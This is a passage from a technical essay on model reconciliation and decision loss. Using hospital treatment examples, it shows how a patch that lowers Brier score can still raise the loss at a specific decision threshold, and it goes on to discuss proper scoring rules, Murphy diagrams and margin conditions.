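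They call Theorem 2.7 the formal version of this picture, but in the theorem the models may disagree only slightly about every patient, rather than strongly about two. The picture is closer to what a hospital would expect, since most good models agree about most patients.

### What the theorem proves

Reconcile can make two models identical while raising the decision loss of at least one of them by 1/2. For every ε below 1/3 and every η below 1, there are a population, a pair of models and a loss function for which this happens.

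In the example, only f1 gets worse. Reconcile never changes f2, whose loss stays at 1, so a hospital that was already using f2 is no worse off. Reconcile raises f1's loss to 1 as well, so a hospital that picked one of the two models at random would see its expected loss rise from 0.75 to 1.

None of this contradicts what Roth and colleagues proved. They promise models that both sides will agree are "superior" to the ones they started with, meaning that the final models have lower squared error and that every model Reconcile discards has failed a test against the data. Here, the original f1 failed because it predicted that 40% of patients would be ill when the rate was 50%, and the new f1 has a better Brier score. Roth and colleagues also expect people to rarely be unsure how to act, which holds here because the two models now recommend the same action for every patient. The theorem shows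 only that a model can be superior in this sense without being better to act on.

Du and colleagues describe the result accurately in their published abstract, where they write that models which nearly agree can lead a decision-maker to "take actions with substantially higher losses". In the theorem, the losses are higher than before Reconcile.

The abstract of the 2024 preprint claimed instead that two models could nearly agree almost everywhere and still recommend different actions for a substantial part of the population. The theorem cannot show this, because its two final models are identical and so recommend the same action for everyone. The preprint already contained the same proof, so the change of wording made the abstract match the theorem.

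The preprint's claim is still true, because two nearly equal predictions can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as they did for the man deciding about a biopsy. Making the models exactly equal would remove that problem. But in Theorem 2.7 the models are already exactly equal, so they can't be improved by bringing them into closer agreement.

### Are the models too bad to matter?

Both models in the theorem predict worse than a forecaster who gives everyone a probability of 0.5. That forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.25, while f1 and f2 score above 0.30. With a general φ, both scores exceed 0.25 by at least φ/2. A hospital using f1 does only as well as one that treats nobody, and a hospital using f2 does worse than one that decides by coin toss. The error would also be easy to catch, since nobody to whom f1 gave 0.45 is ill and everybody to whom it gave 0.35 is.

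This objection isn't serious, because the effect doesn't depend on bad models. In this invented example, 30% of type A patients and 90% of type B patients are ill, and the two types are again equally common. The threshold is still 1/2, each mistake still has a loss of 1, and ε is 0.03.

| | Type A | Type B | Brier score | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.1500 | 0.2 |
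| f1 before | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.2246 | 0.2 |
| f2 before | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.2161 | 0.2 |
| f1 and f2 after | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.2125 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.4 |

Both models now rank the types correctly, and both have a lower Brier score than the best constant forecast, which is 0.6. They also lead to the best action for every patient, because they put type A below the threshold and type B above it.

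The overall rate of disease is 60%, and f1 predicts 49% on average, so Reconcile raises f1 by 0.11, to 0.55 and 0.65. Now f1 is higher than f2 by 0.06, which is still more than ε. The average prediction of f1 is correct and f2 is 0.06 too low on average, so Reconcile raises f2 by 0.06. The models are now identical, and both have better Brier scores. But if the hospital follows them, it treats everyone, including type A, and the loss doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

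This example is worse for Reconcile than the theorem in two respects. Reconciling increases both models' loss, and the models already recommended the same action for every patient, so the hospital had no conflict to resolve. But the loss rises by 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the theorem, because type A patients have a 30% chance of being ill, and treating them is a less harmful mistake than treating people who are certainly healthy. As in the theorem, the rise does not shrink if all the predictions for type A move closer to the threshold.

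The objection does hold for the figure of 1/2. That figure comes from an extreme case in which the hospital ends up wrong about every patient, so it isn't a reasonable estimate of how much worse reconciliation might make a real hospital's decisions.

### Does it depend on a convenient loss function?

The theorem states only that "there exists a loss function" for which the loss rises. Du and colleagues use a very simple one that counts mistakes, not one contrived to produce the result.

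The more contrived part is that the predictions sit right next to the threshold, on the side from which the patch pushes the healthy patients across. If the hospital's threshold had been 0.4, with a loss of 0.4 for a needless treatment and 0.6 for a missed case, the same patch would have led it to treat the sick type as well and lowered its loss from 0.5 to 0.2.

But the example is easy to move to another threshold. Suppose t = 0.2, so that a needless treatment adds a loss of 0.2 and a missed case adds 0.8, and the two types again have true probabilities of 0 and 1. f1 gives them 0.15 and 0.65, and f2 gives them 0.25 and 0.75. Both models are good, with Brier scores of 0.0725 and 0.0625, and f1 leads to no mistakes. But f1's predictions are 0.10 too low on average, so Reconcile turns it into f2. The hospital then treats the healthy half, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

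A similar pair of models exists for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so no threshold is safe in advance for every pair. This matters because Du and colleagues have in mind data scientists who don't know exactly how the hospital will use their models. If they don't know the threshold, they can't tell whether a patch will improve the hospital's decisions, worsen them or leave them unchanged. But the choice of loss function does limit the theorem, which doesn't show that Reconcile is harmful for most thresholds, or even for most thresholds in its own example.

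### How often does this happen?

The theorem doesn't show how often Reconcile raises the decision loss, because a single example is enough to prove it. Roth and colleagues proved that Reconcile lowers squared error, but this example rules out a similar proof that it never raises the decision loss. The harm could still be rare, or Reconcile might usually reduce the loss in practice.

The frequency depends on how many patients have predictions near the threshold, and on how often a shift that is right for the group is wrong for those patients. Both depend on the data and the decision.

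The experiments by Du and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't rely on a hand-picked loss function. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they ran Reconcile and their own method, ReDCal, 500 times each. For every run they drew a new loss function, with a separate random number for each combination of outcome and action. They then compared the two methods' average regret. An average can fall even if the loss rises in many of the runs, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Random numbers are also a poor guide to a hospital's losses, because a missed disease is nearly always worse than a needless treatment.

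Behzad and colleagues do not report how often the loss went up in their 4,517 runs, though they could have counted this using only a threshold, the outcomes and the predictions before and after.

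## Why a lower squared error can mean a higher decision loss

In the two-type example, Reconcile lowered the Brier score of f1 and doubled the hospital's loss. The Brier score averages decision losses over every threshold between 0 and 1, but the hospital uses only one threshold, so a patch can lower the average and still raise the loss at that threshold.

### Squared error as a sum over thresholds

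Suppose many decision-makers use the same model, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. As before, someone with threshold t loses t by treating a healthy patient and 1 − t by leaving a sick one untreated. Suppose also that the model gives one patient a probability f of being sick.

If she is healthy, everyone with a threshold below f treats her needlessly. Their losses add up to

∫₀^f t dt = f²/2.

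If she is ill, everyone with a threshold of f or more leaves her untreated, and their losses add up to

∫_f^1 (1 − t) dt = (1 − f)²/2.

The squared error of the prediction is f² in the first case and (1 − f)² in the second, which is twice the total loss in both. Averaging over all patients gives

Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ L(t) dt,

where L(t) is the model's decision loss for someone with threshold t.

Suppose a model predicts 0.3 for a healthy patient. The 30% of decision-makers with thresholds below 0.3 treat her and lose 0.15 on average, so the average loss over all decision-makers is 0.045. This is half the squared error of the prediction, which is 0.3², or 0.09.

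*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* mistakenly omits the factor of 2 from the identity, even though its table of losses also uses t and 1 − t. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between models. The paper's "regret" is the full decision loss L(t), because it is measured against the decisions of someone who knows each outcome in advance.

The identity also holds for regret in the narrower sense, measured against someone who knows p(x). At each threshold t between f(x) and p(x), the regret is |p(x) − t|, and over all these thresholds it adds up to (f(x) − p(x))²/2. So in the earlier formula for expected squared error, the term (f(x) − p(x))² is twice the total regret, and p(x)(1 − p(x)) is twice the total loss that even someone who knows p(x) can't avoid.

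### Who gains and who loses from the patch

Reconcile raised f1 from 0.45 to 0.55 for the healthy type and from 0.35 to 0.45 for the sick type. Each type makes up half of the population. The effect on a decision-maker depends on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Treated before | Treated after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Everyone | Everyone | t/2 | t/2 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | Healthy type | Everyone | 1/2 | t/2 |
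| 0.45 to 0.55 | Nobody | Healthy type | (1 − t)/2 | 1/2 |
| Above 0.55 | Nobody | Nobody | (1 − t)/2 | (1 − t)/2 |

Decision-makers with thresholds from 0.35 to 0.45 see their loss fall by (1 − t)/2, or 0.30 on average, because they now treat the sick patients they used to miss. Those with thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55 see their loss rise by t/2, or 0.25 on average, because they now treat healthy patients they used to leave untreated. The loss doesn't change for anyone else.

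Each of the two ranges covers a tenth of all thresholds. The gains in one range therefore lower the Brier score by 2 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the increases in loss in the other raise it by 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05, for a net improvement of 0.01. The hospital's threshold of 1/2 is in the range where loss increases, so its loss rises from 0.25 to 0.50, or from 1/2 to 1 in Du and colleagues' units.

This also explains why shrinking the gap φ between the models doesn't help the hospital. Decision-makers with thresholds between 1/2 − φ/2 and 1/2 + φ/2 lose from the patch, so a smaller φ harms fewer of them, but the hospital's threshold of 1/2 is always in that range. The Brier score measures an area, which becomes negligible as the range narrows, however large the loss is at a point inside it.

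### Other scores, other weights

In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005), Buja, Stuetzle and Shen trace the idea to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage in 1971, and credit Schervish with the most general version. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish gives a single method for telling which of two forecasters has done better. It covers every simple decision between two actions and every proper scoring rule.

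A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by reporting p. Schervish's theorem implies that essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of the losses L(t), so these rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

| Score | Weight on threshold t, up to a constant factor | Where the weight is largest |
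|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1 | Equal everywhere |
| Log score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | Near 0 and 1 |
| Boosting loss | 1/(t(1 − t))^(3/2) | Even more heavily near 0 and 1 |
| Spherical score | 1/(2t² − 2t + 1)^(3/2) | Near 1/2 |
| Error rate at a cut-off of 1/2 | All on t = 1/2 | Only at 1/2 |

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. It is the usual training objective for logistic regression. Buja and colleagues derived the boosting loss from boosting, a method that adds up many simple models. The spherical score is common in philosophy.

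The hospital would not have detected the problem with the log score either, because the log score of f1 also improves, from 0.824 to 0.799. The patch lowers the loss by an average of 0.30 at thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45 and raises it by an average of 0.25 at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55. A score therefore gets worse only if it gives the upper range more than about 1.2 times the weight of the lower one. The log and spherical scores don't meet this condition, but the error rate does because all of its weight is at 1/2.

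Buja and colleagues propose a compromise called tailoring. They use weights of the form t^(a − 1)(1 − t)^(b − 1) and choose a and b to concentrate the weight around the threshold of interest. For the hospital, that means a = b, with larger values concentrating the weight more tightly. After the patch, f1's score still improves when a = b = 2 but gets worse when a = b = 20, as the hospital would want.

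Tailoring should help most with simple models, such as linear ones, that can't match p(x) everywhere. A linear model may separate patients well at a threshold of 0.1 with one set of coefficients and at 0.5 with another, but have no single set that does both. Fitting it by squared error then gives up accuracy at some thresholds to improve it at others. Buja and colleagues expect flexible models to gain less from tailoring, because these models can come close to p(x) at many thresholds at once.

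The hospital may know its threshold only roughly. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would find plausible. *A Consequentialist Critique* answers this objection by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, for example 5% to 20%.

That works only if the range is narrow enough. If the hospital is sure its threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the restricted score of f1 rises by about 0.02, correctly indicating a higher decision loss. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the score falls by 0.01, exactly as the full Brier score does, because that range again includes everyone who gains.

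*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives an example in which the better forecaster depends on the range of thresholds. Two invented forecasters, OptimisticOmar and PessimisticPenny, predict how long an event will take to happen. Omar does better on average over thresholds up to six months, but Penny does better over thresholds up to twelve months.

### Accuracy for decisions not yet known

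Philosophers have used Schervish's theorem to ask what accuracy is for. Accuracy-first epistemology holds that closeness to the truth is the only thing that makes a degree of belief good as a belief. Its supporters use this idea to argue, for instance, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Their arguments need a strictly proper score, meaning one where you expect a worse score if you report any probability other than your own.

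But it is hard to see why closeness to the truth should require a proper score. The absolute difference between belief and truth seems a natural measure of closeness, and it isn't proper. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) describes an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who absurdly gives each colour zero has a total error of only 1.

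Levinstein avoids the problem by starting from practical decisions. Alice has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day gives her a loss of 2, and being without it in the rain gives her a loss 3 greater than having it. Rescaled to sum to 1, these losses are 2/5 and 3/5, and her threshold is 2/5, meaning she should take the umbrella if her belief in rain is above that. If this were the only decision she based on that belief, 0.5 would serve her as well as 0.9, because she would take the umbrella either way.

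Usually Alice doesn't know which decisions are coming, but she can weight each threshold by how likely she is to face it and how much would be at stake. Her expected loss, as a function of her degree of belief, is a proper score, and it is strictly proper if she gives some weight to practically every threshold. This explains why proper scores are special, and there are so many of them because people expect to face different decisions.

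The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a house fire matters a lot to someone buying insurance. Levinstein therefore suggests something like the log score for beliefs about fire, at least until the probabilities become too small to affect any decision. Decisions about rain mostly depend on probabilities near the middle, which the spherical score weights most heavily.

The choice of score can change which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose Alice thinks her baseball team has a 50% chance of winning. She can either look up who is pitching, which will move her probability to 75% or 25%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result outright. Looking up the pitcher is better by the Brier score because it gives a lower expected loss (0.1875 against 0.2), but taking the chance is better by the log score (about 0.55 against 0.56).

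The disagreement comes from how the decision losses vary with the threshold. Knowing the pitcher leads to lower losses at thresholds between about 0.31 and 0.69. At thresholds outside that range, the chance of certainty leads to losses that are no higher, and the log score gives those thresholds more weight.

By Levinstein's argument, the Brier score is the right one for a data scientist who considers every threshold equally likely and equally important. The data scientist should accept the patch to f1 because it lowers the expected loss by 0.005. The hospital knows its threshold is 1/2, so it should give that threshold all the weight and reject the patch. Both can be right while agreeing on every fact about the patients, because they have different information about the decision.

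Many epistemologists would object that this confuses accuracy with usefulness. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* describes a "puritan" position, associated with the philosopher James Joyce, on which a measure of accuracy must not depend on anyone's preferences or interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two arguments that single out the Brier score without appealing to decisions.

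Levinstein concedes that a purely epistemic account may yet succeed, but that wouldn't help the hospital. Even if the Brier score is the one true measure of accuracy, and the patched f1 is therefore more accurate than the original, the hospital still loses twice as much by acting on the patched version.

A referee raised an objection that Levinstein found harder to answer and that matters more in medicine. Alice takes her umbrella if she expects rain, but she would leave it at home if she knew the rain would be very light. Her decision could be treated as a bet on rain or as a bet on rain that isn't light, and the choice determines which of her beliefs the loss counts against. Levinstein has no general solution but leans towards using the finest distinctions the person can make.

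A hospital has the same problem if "has the disease" includes mild cases that need no treatment. It should then compare the threshold with the probability that a patient has a case worth treating, and no choice of weights can correct a model that predicts something else.

Levinstein also assumes that neither the belief nor the action affects whether the event happens. This is reasonable when the question is whether a patient already has a disease, but it fails when a model predicts death within five years and treatment is meant to prevent that death.

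### When one model is better for everyone

Plotting L(t) against t shows whether a model is better for every decision-maker. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who used similar ones in 1977. The area under a model's curve is half its Brier score. If one model's curve is never above another's, the first model dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good at every threshold and therefore under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, some decision-makers should prefer one model and some the other.

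The curves for f1 before and after the patch cross at a threshold of 0.45. To find this crossing, it is enough to compare the curves at each value that either model predicted and just below it, because on a given set of patients the difference between the curves can jump only at those values and is a straight line in between.

Two models with the same Brier score have the same area under their curves, so if one has a lower loss at some thresholds, the other has a lower loss at others. This is the typical situation in model multiplicity. In the earlier table of four patients, f1 and f2 have the same loss at most thresholds. Between 0.1 and 0.2, f1 is better because it gave patient 4, who was healthy, a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Between 0.8 and 0.9, f2 is better because it gave patient 1, who was sick, a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8. A hospital with a threshold of 0.15 would therefore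 do better with f1, and one with a threshold of 0.85 would do better with f2.

*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance pricing, likewise says that dominance should not be expected between two roughly equally accurate models, such as a neural network and a gradient boosting model. Ehm and colleagues compared ten artificial forecasters that each gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each had the lowest loss alone at some thresholds.

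Ehm and colleagues cite a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert that one forecaster dominates another if both report the true rate given what they know and the first knows everything the second does and more. For example, a hospital that reported the exact rate of disease for each combination of symptoms and blood test result would do at least as well, at any threshold, as one that reported the exact rate given symptoms alone.

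Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions exactly, but something similar can happen. Ehm and colleagues compared a survey of professional economists with a statistical model. Both gave the probability that the American economy was shrinking in the current quarter. Over 186 quarters the economists had the lower loss at every threshold, and at low thresholds the difference was too large to be easily explained by chance. The economists did better partly because they could see data from within the quarter, which the model didn't use.

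A similar result holds for calibrated models. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) cites a proof by Krüger and Ziegel that one calibrated model dominates another if their Lorenz curves do not cross. Here a Lorenz curve shows the share of total predicted risk that belongs to the lowest-risk 10% of patients, the lowest-risk 20%, and so on.

In Levinstein's example, Carol always gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, Bob always gives 0.6 or 0.4, and Alice trusts both to be calibrated. Alice should prefer Carol's predictions for any decision because they are more spread out. But one calibrated model is better than another for every decision only if their Lorenz curves don't cross, and curves that don't cross are "very rare in practice" with real models.

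The condition most relevant to Reconcile is that every patient's new prediction lies between the old one and p(x). When this holds, the new model dominates the old one, by an argument that Ehm and colleagues give. Decision loss then can't rise at any threshold, because a prediction that moves towards p(x) without passing it can cross a threshold only in the right direction. The patch to f1 met this condition only for the sick patients. Reconcile can't check the condition, because it has only the group's average outcome.

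The hospital can instead estimate the two curves from patients whose outcomes it knows. If it is sure of its threshold, it needs only one point on each curve. But the difference at that point comes entirely from patients whose two predictions fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and there may be few of them. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* warns that chance variation in the outcomes affects the diagram, so a small difference between two curves may not reappear in the next set of patients.

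Ehm and colleagues also draw Murphy diagrams for forecasts of quantities, such as wind speed and inflation. But if the hospital needs a probability for each of three diseases, a threshold is no longer a single number. Ehm and colleagues conclude from earlier mathematical results that a similar breakdown into simple decisions does not appear feasible in that case.

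## When near-agreement is harmless and when it is costly

Suppose nobody is ill, but f1 gives every patient a 0.49 probability of illness and f2 gives every patient 0.51, a difference of only 0.02. A hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is above 1/2, and each mistake has a loss of 1. With f1, the hospital treats nobody and has an average loss of 0, but with f2 it treats everybody and has an average loss of 1, the highest possible.

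In the two-type example, the loss rose even though Reconcile had made the models identical. Here the problem is the small difference that near-agreement still allows. The predictions straddle the threshold, with one below it and the other above. How much this matters depends on the true probability, as this invented example shows:

| True probability, same for everyone | Loss with f1 = 0.49 | Loss with f2 = 0.51 | Difference |
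|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If the truth is close to the threshold, both actions lead to about the same loss, so it hardly matters which model the hospital uses. The losses differ greatly only when the truth is far from both predictions.

### How many patients straddle, and what is at stake

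Only the straddling patients can make the losses differ, because the hospital takes the same action for everyone else with either model. For each straddling patient, |2p(x) − 1| is at stake, the amount by which a wrong choice raises the expected loss. It follows that

difference in decision loss ≤ share of patients who straddle × average of |2p(x) − 1| among them.

This bound comes from an elementary calculation, not a published theorem. If 4% of patients straddle and the average stake is 0.1, the losses differ by at most 0.004. The actual difference can be smaller, because f1 may be right about some straddling patients and f2 about others.

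Near-agreement limits the first factor but not the second. If two predictions differ by at most ε and straddle the threshold, f1's prediction is within ε of the threshold. The straddling share is therefore at most the share of patients whose f1 prediction is that close, plus the exempt share η. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and ε and η are both 0.01, at most 2% + 1% = 3% of patients straddle at a hospital where f1's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a hospital where 40% of patients have f1 predictions between 0.49 and 0.51, the limit is 41%.

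The ridge and plain regressions for thrombosis had many straddling patients but little at stake, so their average losses were nearly equal.

### If one model is close to the truth

Near-agreement is much more useful when one of the models is known to be good. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, study the hospital's method of estimating a probability and then acting on whether it exceeds 1/2. They write regret as an average over all patients, where a patient counts as |2p(x) − 1| if the action is wrong and zero if it is right.

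An action can be wrong only if f(x) and p(x) are on opposite sides of 1/2. In that case the distance from p(x) to 1/2 is no greater than the distance from p(x) to f(x), so |2p(x) − 1| is at most 2|f(x) − p(x)|. Averaging over all patients gives

regret ≤ 2 E|f(x) − p(x)|,

where E stands for the average over patients. A model that is off by 0.03 on average therefore has a regret of at most 0.06. (When the two mistakes have losses of t and 1 − t instead, the same argument works for any threshold and the factor of 2 disappears.)

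The Brier score gives a similar limit. A model's excess Brier score, meaning its score minus that of p(x), is the average of (f(x) − p(x))². An average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, so

regret ≤ 2 √(excess Brier score).

An excess of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 0.2. For example, if every true probability is 0.40 and the model predicts just above 0.50 for everyone, the excess is about 0.01 and the regret is 0.2.

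A patch that lowers the Brier score therefore lowers an upper bound on regret, but regret itself may still rise. In the earlier example with disease rates of 30% and 90%, Reconcile reduced f1's excess Brier score from 0.0746 to 0.0625. The bound fell from 0.55 to 0.50, but regret rose from 0 to 0.2.

Now suppose f1 is close to the truth and f2 nearly agrees with it. The average distance from f2 to the truth is at most the average distance from f2 to f1, plus the average distance from f1 to the truth. The first of these is at most ε + η, because predictions for the exempt patients can differ by up to 1. So

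regret of f2 ≤ 2(E|f1(x) − p(x)| + ε + η).

If f1 has an average error of 0.03 and ε = η = 0.01, f1's regret is at most 0.06 and f2's is at most 0.10. The limit for f2 follows from the bound above in one step and is not a separate published result. We can use it only if we know that f1 is close to the truth. If both models could be far from the truth, their agreement sets no useful limit on the regret of either.

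### If few true probabilities are near the threshold

Errors in the predictions matter less when most patients are clearly above or below the threshold. Audibert and Tsybakov express this with a margin condition. For some constants C and γ (their α), and for every distance s above zero, the share of patients whose true probability is within s of 1/2, but not exactly 1/2, must be at most C × s^γ. A larger γ means that fewer patients are close to the threshold. With γ = 0, every distribution of true probabilities satisfies the condition. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share 2s of patients are within s of the threshold, so C = 2 and γ = 1.

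Suppose every prediction is within δ of the truth. The hospital can then choose wrongly only for patients whose true probability is within δ of 1/2. These make up at most C × δ^γ of the population, and each wrong choice adds at most 2δ to the loss. Multiplying the two gives

regret ≤ 2C δ^(1+γ).

For evenly spread probabilities, this limit is 4δ². With δ = 0.05 it is 0.01, a tenth of the 0.10 limit that holds without the condition. Halving δ would divide the lower limit by four and the other by two.

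Audibert and Tsybakov also prove a version for squared error, in which regret is at most a constant times the excess Brier score raised to the power (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). The power is 1/2 without a margin condition and 2/3 when γ = 1. For evenly spread probabilities, the worst case can be calculated directly. The errors that raise regret most for a given Brier score are those that push patients just across the threshold, starting with the patients closest to it, which gives a regret of 2(1.5 × excess)^(2/3):

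| Excess Brier score | Highest regret, any true probabilities | Highest regret, evenly spread true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

The condition makes little difference for a poor model and a large one for a very good model.

It also affects how much data a hospital needs. Suppose a record consists of four measurements, and p(x) changes smoothly with them (a smoothness of 2 in the technical sense). The best guaranteed bound on regret shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of patients in the training data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many patients. With γ = 1, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many. These rates assume that patients' records cover the range of possible measurements without sparse regions.

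The most favourable case is when no patient's true probability is close to the threshold of 1/2, except perhaps exactly at it. If the gap is at least 0.1 on each side, regret is at most the share of patients whose predictions are off by more than 0.1. A model that is within 0.1 of the truth for 97% of patients has a regret of at most 0.03, however wrong it is about the other 3%.

Hospitals should not count on such a corridor. Audibert and Tsybakov state that γ can't be greater than 1 if p(x) is smooth and crosses 1/2 inside a range that patients' records cover without gaps. When risk rises gradually with age or blood pressure, some patients will be close to the threshold. A corridor is more plausible when the records fall into separate clusters, with no patients between them.

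The margin condition is useful only for a model already known to be close to p(x), or for a second model that nearly agrees with that model. In the example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, every true probability is 0, so the corridor around 1/2 is as wide as possible. The same is true in the two-type example, where the true probabilities are 0 and 1. If the predictions are far from the truth, a wide corridor makes matters worse, because every wrong action then has a large loss.

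### The few patients exempt from agreement

Near-agreement allows the predictions to differ by any amount for the exempt share η of patients. If no mistake has a loss above 1, these patients can add at most η to the difference in losses, but that may be more than all the other patients add. For example, if the true probabilities are evenly spread, f1 is always within 0.03 of the truth, and f2 is within 0.01 of f1 for all but 1% of patients, the margin bound limits f2's regret to 0.0064 for the 99%, and the remaining 1% can add up to another 0.01.

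The exempt patients may be the ones with the most to lose. In another invented example, a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 for most patients and 500 for the frailest 1%. If the models disagree only about the frail patients, they nearly agree with η = 0.01, but their average losses can differ by 5. Even disagreement about all the other patients could not produce a difference that large.

Du and colleagues assume that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome, not directly on the patient's record, so their results do not directly cover this example. A hospital could treat decisions about frail patients and decisions about other patients as separate problems, each with its own limit on disagreement. A limit that holds for 99% of all patients is not enough, because all of the frail patients could be in the exempt 1%.

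### Rare disasters

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a disaster that would cost 10,000. The precaution is worthwhile when 10,000p(x) is more than 1, so the threshold for p(x) is 0.0001.

At this threshold, a gap of 0.005 between two models can make a large difference to the expected loss. Suppose f1 predicts a probability of 0.00005 and f2 predicts 0.00505, so that only f2 leads to the precaution. If the true probability is 0.005, following f1 gives an expected loss of 50 and following f2 gives a loss of 1. If the true probability is 0.00005, the losses are 0.5 and 1. Someone who can't tell which model is right therefore risks an extra expected loss of 49 by following f1, but only 0.5 by following f2.

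The difference barely affects the Brier score. When the true probability is 0.005, f1's excess score is about 0.000025. Running Reconcile with ε = 0.01 would leave both models unchanged, since their predictions already agree to within 0.005. To be useful here, ε would have to be small compared with the threshold of 0.0001.

The problem remains when the losses are rescaled so that the largest is 1, as Du and colleagues do. The loss from taking the precaution is then 0.0001, and a tolerance of 0.001 on expected loss is ten times that, even though it sounds strict.

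Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues more generally that being good at forecasting whether something will happen doesn't make someone good at acting on it. He tells of a trader whose manager thinks he is contradicting himself by expecting the market to go up while betting on it going down. The two are consistent if, to use invented numbers, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1 and a 30% chance of falling by 10. The average change is then 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the trader is right to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely. Taleb also mentions financial options that have less than one chance in a thousand of paying anything and may still be worth buying.

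Taleb's main mathematical point is that when the size of a disaster is uncertain, multiplying the probability that a loss exceeds some level K by K can greatly understate the expected loss from such events. For thin-tailed losses, such as those that follow a normal distribution, the product is nearly right when K is large. For fat-tailed losses, where the probability of exceeding K falls in proportion to K^(−a), the average loss beyond K is a/(a − 1) times K. With a = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration, that factor is about 7.7.

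If the disasters in the example all cost at least 10,000 and their sizes follow this distribution, the average disaster costs about 77,000, and the threshold for the precaution falls from 0.0001 to 0.000013. Two people who both put the probability at exactly 0.00005 could then make different decisions because they disagree about the loss. Someone who assumed that every disaster costs 10,000 would skip the precaution, while someone who used the true average would take it.

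Taleb goes further and claims that when losses are fat-tailed, a good record in yes-or-no forecasting may even be a sign of bad results. This doesn't carry over to an ordinary treatment decision, because he counts a single patient's survival or cure over a fixed period as a truly yes-or-no case, though he excludes anything to do with epidemics. A hospital that treats one patient at a time, and knows roughly how much harm each mistake does, needs only the probability and the threshold to decide whether to treat.

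### Many outcomes at once

Small gaps can also add up. Suppose a driver's route has 1,000 stretches of road, each with some chance of a one-minute delay. If f2's probability is 0.001 higher than f1's on every stretch, f2's expected total delay is one minute longer. A driver comparing this route with another may choose differently depending on the model, even though the models nearly agree about every stretch.

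The gaps add up to a minute only because they all have the same sign. If their signs were independent and random, the total would typically be about 0.03 minutes. But models can easily err in one direction, for instance if one of them doesn't account for snow.

When exactly one of the outcomes can happen, the differences between the two models' probabilities sum to zero, but the decision may still change. Suppose there are 1,000 possible diseases. f1 gives each a probability of 0.001, while f2 gives the first 500 a probability of 0.002 each and the rest zero. No probability differs by more than 0.001, but if a treatment works only against the first 500 diseases, its chance of working is 50% according to f1 and 100% according to f2.

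Squared error understates the gap between such models. In both examples, the gaps add up to 1, but the squared gaps add up to 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001. Recovering the total gap from that sum requires taking its square root, about 0.03, and multiplying by the square root of 1,000. For the same reason, the bounds on decision loss that Du and colleagues prove contain a factor of √d, where d is the number of outcomes.

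In *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues consider decisions such as choosing a route, where someone predicts d quantities and then picks the best plan that the constraints allow. They correct a model until its average error on certain groups of cases, weighted by group size, is within a tolerance. The payoff the model predicts for plans chosen using its predictions then differs from their actual average payoff by at most 2dM times the tolerance, where M is the largest value any of the quantities can take.

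With 1,000 quantities and M = 1, guaranteeing the payoff to within 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.000005. The upper bound on the number of corrections needed to reach that tolerance is 40 trillion. This is a worst case, and as with Reconcile, the actual number may be far smaller, but it gives an idea of how quickly the guarantees weaken as the number of outcomes grows.

### When places are limited

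So far we have assumed that the hospital can treat everyone above a fixed threshold. Often it has a fixed number of places instead and gives them to the patients with the highest predictions. The threshold is then the prediction of the last patient to get a place, and a tiny change in the predictions can reorder the patients near it.

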